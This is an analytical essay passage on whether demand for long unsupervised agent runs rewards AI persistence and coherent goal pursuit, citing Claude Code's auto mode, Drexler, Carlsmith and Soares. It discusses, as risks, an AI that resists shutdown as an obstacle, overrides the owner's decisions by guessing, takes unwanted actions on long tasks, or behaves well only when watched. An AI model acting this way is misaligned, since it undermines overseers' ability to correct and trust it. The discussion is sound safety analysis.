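Long jobs are also more likely to include something that needs a person. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that every occupation in the O*NET database includes at least one task that Claude doesn't handle. If a job has 20 tasks, each with a 5% chance of needing a person, the chance of finishing without one is 36%.

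Anthropic also asked people what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. More than half hoped for things like working with AI on something meaningful, or having a career that still mattered. Slightly more than half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their work, so some must have mentioned both. But tedious work is often a series of short jobs, like a weekly report, and an agent doesn't have to run for days to do those.

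People who used Claude in more automated ways thought AI could do more of their work. They may have learned this by handing over whole tasks, as the explanation about practice suggests, or they may have believed it before they started.

About 30% of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Anthropic left out people who seldom use Claude. This sample should contain plenty of people who want long unsupervised runs, but the published results don't include how long respondents would like to leave an agent alone.

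Companies blame their own systems as well as the agents. In Anthropic's late 2025 survey of more than 500 technical leaders, 46% said connecting agents to existing systems was a barrier to using them, 42% cited data quality, and 39% cited managing change. By contrast, the builders in Pan and colleagues' survey most often put technical performance first. Lack of trust and lack of reorganisation therefore both seem to limit the use of agents, at least for agents in general.

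### When Claude Code stopped asking for permission

Claude Code used to ask for approval at every step by default, so people couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action instead and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic offered auto mode as a preview in March, released it to all users in July, and made it the default for individual subscribers and small teams on 14 August.

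According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off. Users approved 97% of the permission requests they did see, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. They wanted to stop approving routine steps while keeping a say in what the agent was going to do.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the old default. Much of this increase may come from removing approval requests rather than from more demand for long runs. Suppose eight approval requests divide a nine-minute turn into nine one-minute stretches. Without the requests, Claude works for nine minutes between interruptions, but the turn is no longer than before.

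The comparison also appeared a week before the default changed, so it probably reflects people who had chosen auto mode or whose employers had chosen it for them. Anthropic's finding that adopters at business customers produce about 25% more pull requests has the same problem, and the extra pull requests could come from more short jobs rather than longer ones.

The best evidence of unmet demand comes from Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. Engineers there disliked approving every action, but security and legal concerns ruled out skipping the checks altogether. Before Anthropic's auto mode existed, one engineer, Kai Zhou, had started building a tool that approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

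Zhou has since left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and it produced three pull requests. His team uses such runs to improve its driving software's scores on automatic tests, so the agent can check by itself whether a change helped. Zhou usually runs three or four sessions at once, though, and checks on them when needed.

At the software company Gusto, Chad Kunsman also wanted fewer interruptions, but he works in bursts of about 20 minutes and wasn't looking for longer runs. Anthropic chose both customers for its article, so they don't show which kind of customer is more common.

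An overnight run is especially attractive because nobody is at work to check it anyway. A three-day run would continue through working hours, when an engineer could easily check the results, and the earlier arithmetic on checking suggests that waiting longer than a day often gains little.

Independent records don't show a surge in long turns. Baumann and colleagues' sessions run to September, which includes the first weeks of the new default, and the longest turns rose and fell over the year without a lasting increase. But many of the programmers in those sessions may have switched off the requests before then, and habits may take longer than a few weeks to change.

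Anthropic could get a much better answer by comparing customers on different plans, because it initially kept the old default for Enterprise customers when it introduced auto mode. Suppose that over the same weeks, the longest turns went from 45 to 70 minutes on team plans and from 45 to 55 on Enterprise plans. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new default, it added about 15 of the extra 25 minutes on team plans.

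### Better models and different prices

People once had little reason to leave agents alone because the agents were unreliable. According to AI Engineer's account of an Anthropic talk at its 2026 conference, early agents worked remotely while the user did something else, but they soon hit an error and came back to the user, so they did little to reduce supervision. Leaving an agent alone is more worthwhile when it can get further before it needs help, as the explanation about trust predicts. The turn lengths published so far don't clearly confirm this.

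If price were the main barrier, long Copilot sessions should have become rarer compared with short ones after GitHub switched to token prices in June. Liu and colleagues' Copilot records can't show whether this happened, because they cover only one week, after the switch. Anthropic's large cut in the price of rereading stored text should have the opposite effect, because it saves the most money on long runs. Usage records from before and after that cut would show whether customers responded with longer runs or just more runs.

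### Factories and electric motors

Slow uptake doesn't necessarily mean weak demand. Johnston and colleagues compare agents with the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 paper. At first, many factory owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else. The larger gains came when they redesigned their factories around many small motors, which let them arrange the machines to suit the work. This took decades, partly because owners had to pay for new buildings and learn new ways to organise production.

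Agents might follow a similar course. A company that adds an agent to its existing process, with a manager approving each step, may see no benefit in letting the agent work alone for long. It might start to want that if it wrote better tests and put one person in charge of the whole job. Anthropic's interviews with customers fit this idea, since the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's work.

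But a delay doesn't prove that demand is hidden. Electrification is a famous example of a slow start because it eventually succeeded, but plenty of other products started slowly and never became popular. Suppose 20 out of 100 new technologies eventually succeed. If 18 of those 20 start slowly, and so do 64 of the 80 that fail, then 18 of the 82 slow starters succeed, or 22%, compared with 20% of all 100. A slow start is therefore almost no evidence of whether a technology will succeed.

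Experimenting with agents is also much cheaper than rebuilding a factory. At $6 an hour, a company can try a 12-hour overnight run for $72. Johnston and colleagues suggest that new ways of working may therefore spread faster. If they are right, the longer companies go without using multi-day runs, the less convincing it will be to say that they haven't yet reorganised their work to use them.

Companies that redesign their work around agents may still prefer many short runs, each with a result that someone can check, over long ones. Factories similarly gained by dividing their power among many small motors.

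## Does demand for long runs reward persistent pursuit of goals?

Demand rewards some persistence, meaning a tendency to keep working on a task despite obstacles, delays and distractions. Buyers want an agent that can fix a failed test without help but stops when a decision is theirs to make. The clearest demand for agents that work alone for very long periods comes from AI laboratories, which want them for their own research.

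### The argument in four steps

The argument that markets will push AI towards pursuing goals runs like this:

1. Buyers pay more for agents that finish long tasks alone.
2. Developers train their models to do what buyers pay for.
3. An agent needs persistence to finish long tasks.
4. Training for persistence produces systems that pursue goals coherently, so that their actions in many different situations serve the same ends.

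The conclusion matters because such a system might treat a person who tries to switch it off as another obstacle to overcome. Yudkowsky and Soares make nearly the whole argument in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of their book about the dangers of AI. They write that laboratories make AI agentic because users want agentic AI and building it makes business sense, and that AIs tend to become more "driven" as training makes them more effective. Other authors defend particular steps of the argument.

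The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the economic case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives people information to act on, as a map program does when it suggests a route, while an agent AI acts by itself. Branwen argues that buyers want results rather than advice, and that people slow down whatever they supervise. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, faster software can at most double the program's speed.

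Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to look at and how long to think about a problem. That would give developers a reason to build agents even if buyers didn't care about autonomy. But neither argument is about long runs, since the agents Branwen has in mind include programs that trade shares in milliseconds without human approval.

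In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that AI will be much more useful if it can do "agentic planning", which means using a model of how the world works to make and carry out plans for reaching an objective. Selling a product or running a scientific experiment seems to need this. But Carlsmith doesn't assume that the objectives are long-term. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as an agentic planner although it plans only for the current game.

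Carlsmith is cautious about how much planning AI will need. He thinks people have often been wrong when they predicted that AI would need the same abilities humans use for a task. He also gives two reasons to expect planning even if a particular task doesn't benefit from it. Training a general planner may be the most efficient way to automate many different jobs, or planning may appear unintentionally as systems become more sophisticated. He gives most weight to the usefulness of planning, though, and would be reassured if planners turned out to have no special advantage.

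Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that being able to complete long tasks and wanting things are almost the same property. By "wanting" he means only the observable behavior of returning to the same target whatever gets in the way. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples in this sense, but one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in would, whatever was going on inside it.

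Soares adds that the target may not be the one the developers intended. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented birth control. He warns that an AI that had learned to overcome every obstacle to some unintended target would be hard to stop.

### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that competition gives no one a strong reason to build open-ended agents. He reasons that customers value AI for the tasks it performs, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that developers can supply each of these as a service. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time.

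Drexler's main example is engineering design. One component discusses with the customer what to build, another turns the answer into technical specifications, and others generate designs, simulate them and score them. None of these components has a goal beyond its own task. Developers who make the components more efficient will also tend to remove any activity that doesn't help with the task. Drexler calls human oversight of this process "a source of value", because the design is only good if it is what people want.

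Drexler and Branwen both expect AI to take control where speed is decisive, as in financial trading, but they disagree about how far this extends. Drexler argues that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, and that a system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. The company that moved its invoicing records waited two days for people to answer the agent's questions, but the delay may have done no harm if nobody urgently needed the new database.

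Drexler's account allows for multi-day runs. An agent that spends 60 hours rewriting part of an invoicing program within a fixed budget and then stops is providing a bounded service. Even strong sales of such runs wouldn't show that buyers want open-ended agents. An agent told to increase the company's profits forever would be open-ended, and Drexler thinks people who deliberately build such systems will create particularly difficult problems. OpenAI's example of a dot that keeps looking for customers as a business grows is a mild version of this, although it works in short bursts.

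Carlsmith points out that dividing up the work doesn't necessarily remove the planning. One program could propose business plans, another could predict what each would earn, and a third could predict whether people would judge it legal and ethical. Together they would plan to maximise the company's earnings, even though none of them had that goal. Drexler also accepts that combinations of services might behave like agents in ways nobody intended. His approach works less well for jobs that are hard to divide, such as a long search for an occasional fault.

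### Which kind of persistence buyers pay for

Buyers pay for agents that need less help, but they mostly want to stop giving routine help. Claude Code users, for example, approved nearly every permission request but rejected many of the plans they saw. Intercom's customers also valued planned handovers to a person.

Suppose an agent meets 20 obstacles while moving the invoicing company's database. Eighteen are technical, such as a missing piece of software, and two are choices that only the company can make, such as which duplicate records to keep. Each question takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, at $100 an hour. If the agent guesses at either choice, it has a 30% chance of being wrong, and each wrong guess costs $2,000 to repair.

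| What the agent does | Cost of the engineer's time | Expected cost of wrong guesses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at every obstacle | $333 | $0 | $333 |
| Pushes past every obstacle | $0 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Solves the technical problems and asks about the choices | $33 | $0 | $33 |

The company would pay most for an agent that keeps working through technical problems but stops when a decision is the company's to make. If a wrong guess cost less than about $56 to repair, though, the company would save money by letting the agent guess. Demand therefore rewards agents that persist regardless mainly in work like prototypes, where mistakes hardly matter.

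This assumes that the company notices wrong guesses, but people often miss an agent's mistakes. A company that can't tell a wrong guess from a right one may prefer an agent that never asks questions, and so reward more persistence than is good for its business.

Even when buyers want a project to continue for weeks, the model itself may not need to be persistent. A harness can store the goal and restart the agent, and a fleet of short-lived agents can finish the job. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 did better on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive games, with one setting that kept the model's earlier reasoning available and another that condensed long histories. Developers can therefore sell some of this continuity without training a model to be more persistent, although the model still has to make good use of what the harness saves.

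Pricing doesn't always favour persistence either. A seller that earns money only from successful results wants an agent that gives up when further work is unlikely to earn back its cost.

### Short tasks reward getting past obstacles too

A good reply to this is that persistence doesn't depend on demand for long runs. Even in a ten-minute run, an agent may encounter a failed test, a missing file and an error message that makes no sense, and the user will be annoyed if it gives up at the first one.

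Suppose a short task contains five obstacles and a long one contains fifty. An agent that gets past each obstacle 90% of the time finishes 59% of short tasks (0.9⁵) but only about 0.5% of long ones (0.9⁵⁰). At 99%, it finishes 95% of short tasks and 61% of long ones. A developer might make that improvement only to please buyers who need short tasks done, and would still get an agent that can finish most long ones.

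The example leaves out that an agent running for three days also has to keep to the original goal after thousands of steps. Ten-minute tasks give it little practice at that. Demand for short tasks may therefore produce agents that are very good at getting past obstacles but still lose track of large projects, as Cursor's single agent did when it tried to build a web browser.

### Training for tests and for future customers

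Buyers influence training only indirectly. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, OpenAI trains its coding agent in the same kind of isolated environment in which customers use it, which makes the training more like real work. But the reward in training usually comes from a score, such as the number of tests the agent's code passes, not from a customer's decision to pay.

Benchmark scores can reward more persistence than customers would. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks depend on a choice that only the program's owner can make. If nobody is there to answer, an agent that stops to ask fails all 10, while an agent that guesses might get five right. Guessing would then raise the score by five points, though many customers would prefer the agent that asks. METR's tests involve no human interaction, so a developer that wants a long time horizon has a reason to train an agent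 that doesn't wait for help.

Developers also have to decide what to train for well before they can sell the result. They may reasonably train for customers they expect to have next year, or for a few heavy users who bring in much of the revenue. Even very rare three-day runs could bring in enough money for a developer to care a great deal about them.

### What laboratories want for themselves

OpenAI says it wants agents that work alone for longer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the "core thrust of our research program" was to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

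OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that the intern and the full researcher differ in how long the system can work autonomously and how specific its task has to be (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype*). Longer autonomous work is therefore part of OpenAI's research goal, regardless of what its customers buy.

Anthropic's researchers were interested in long runs before many customers could buy them. In Metacast's *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, a 2025 podcast with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, a speaker said AI could already handle very hard math and programming problems, but "we haven't yet demonstrated long-running agentic performance".

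A shortage of researchers is one reason laboratories want these agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, on Anthropic's alignment blog, that they have far more promising ideas than people to work on them. They built agents that propose ideas, run experiments and use the results to choose what to try next. The agents did better than human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

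AI labs can also profit from long runs that no customer buys. OpenAI writes that its agents' research can help improve the models its customers depend on. If a week-long run leads to a better model, OpenAI can recover the cost of the run from millions of people who use that model for one-minute tasks.

OpenAI already uses agents heavily. It says that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices it charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000.

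These amounts don't show that OpenAI's agents run alone for days. Together, the research organisation's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours, for every day of human work. That total could come from one agent working around the clock or from three working beside the researcher during office hours. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities.

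So far, OpenAI's demand for agents that work alone for very long periods is mostly an aim. That aim is still important evidence, because OpenAI decides what to train its models for. Weak demand from customers wouldn't remove this pressure to train agents for long runs, but laboratories would have to pay for more of the training themselves.

### From persistence to goals

There is little direct evidence of how much persistence long tasks require, though it seems almost obvious that they require some. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* starts from the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability all contribute to success on long tasks, and measures such abilities with small artificial tests. The highest correlation with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, was 0.95, for a simple test of adaptability rather than persistence. Three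 other tests had correlations above 0.8. But strong models tend to do well on most tests, so these preliminary results don't show that any one ability is necessary.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks. It often kept trying where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better during long runs, and gave users more control. A developer that wants a useful product therefore has reasons to train for restraint as well as persistence, at least when it notices the problem.

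Whether such training leads to coherent goals is much less certain. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that developers might use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on tasks that last a week or a month at most. By default, he would expect a badly trained model to seek a high score over that period, whereas taking over the world would make sense only for a system with much longer-term goals. Shah accepts that short-term goals might generalise into long-term ones, but knows of no argument that this is likely.

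Soares and Drexler draw different lessons from evolution. Soares thinks humans didn't end up with goals by accident, because achieving anything difficult depends largely on having a target and returning to it. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), Drexler points out that every intelligence people have known arose through biological evolution, and argues that AI is different enough to change what we should expect.

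A reviewer of Soares's post on LessWrong suggests that an AI might want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that the second desire might win when the two conflict. Buyers who reward agents for stopping at the right moment could encourage this, but they could just as easily encourage an agent that stops only when it expects someone to notice.

Evidence about demand can't settle these questions, because buyers pay for what an agent does and rarely know why it does it. Suppose two agents each spend three days rewriting the invoicing program. One uses a model that has learned to hold on to a goal, while the other relies on a harness that restates the goal to the model every hour. Both return to the task after every setback, so both systems want to finish it in Soares's sense, and the company would pay the same for either. To tell them apart, researchers would have to experiment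 on the model itself, for example by replacing the goal halfway through and checking whether the model still worked towards the old one.
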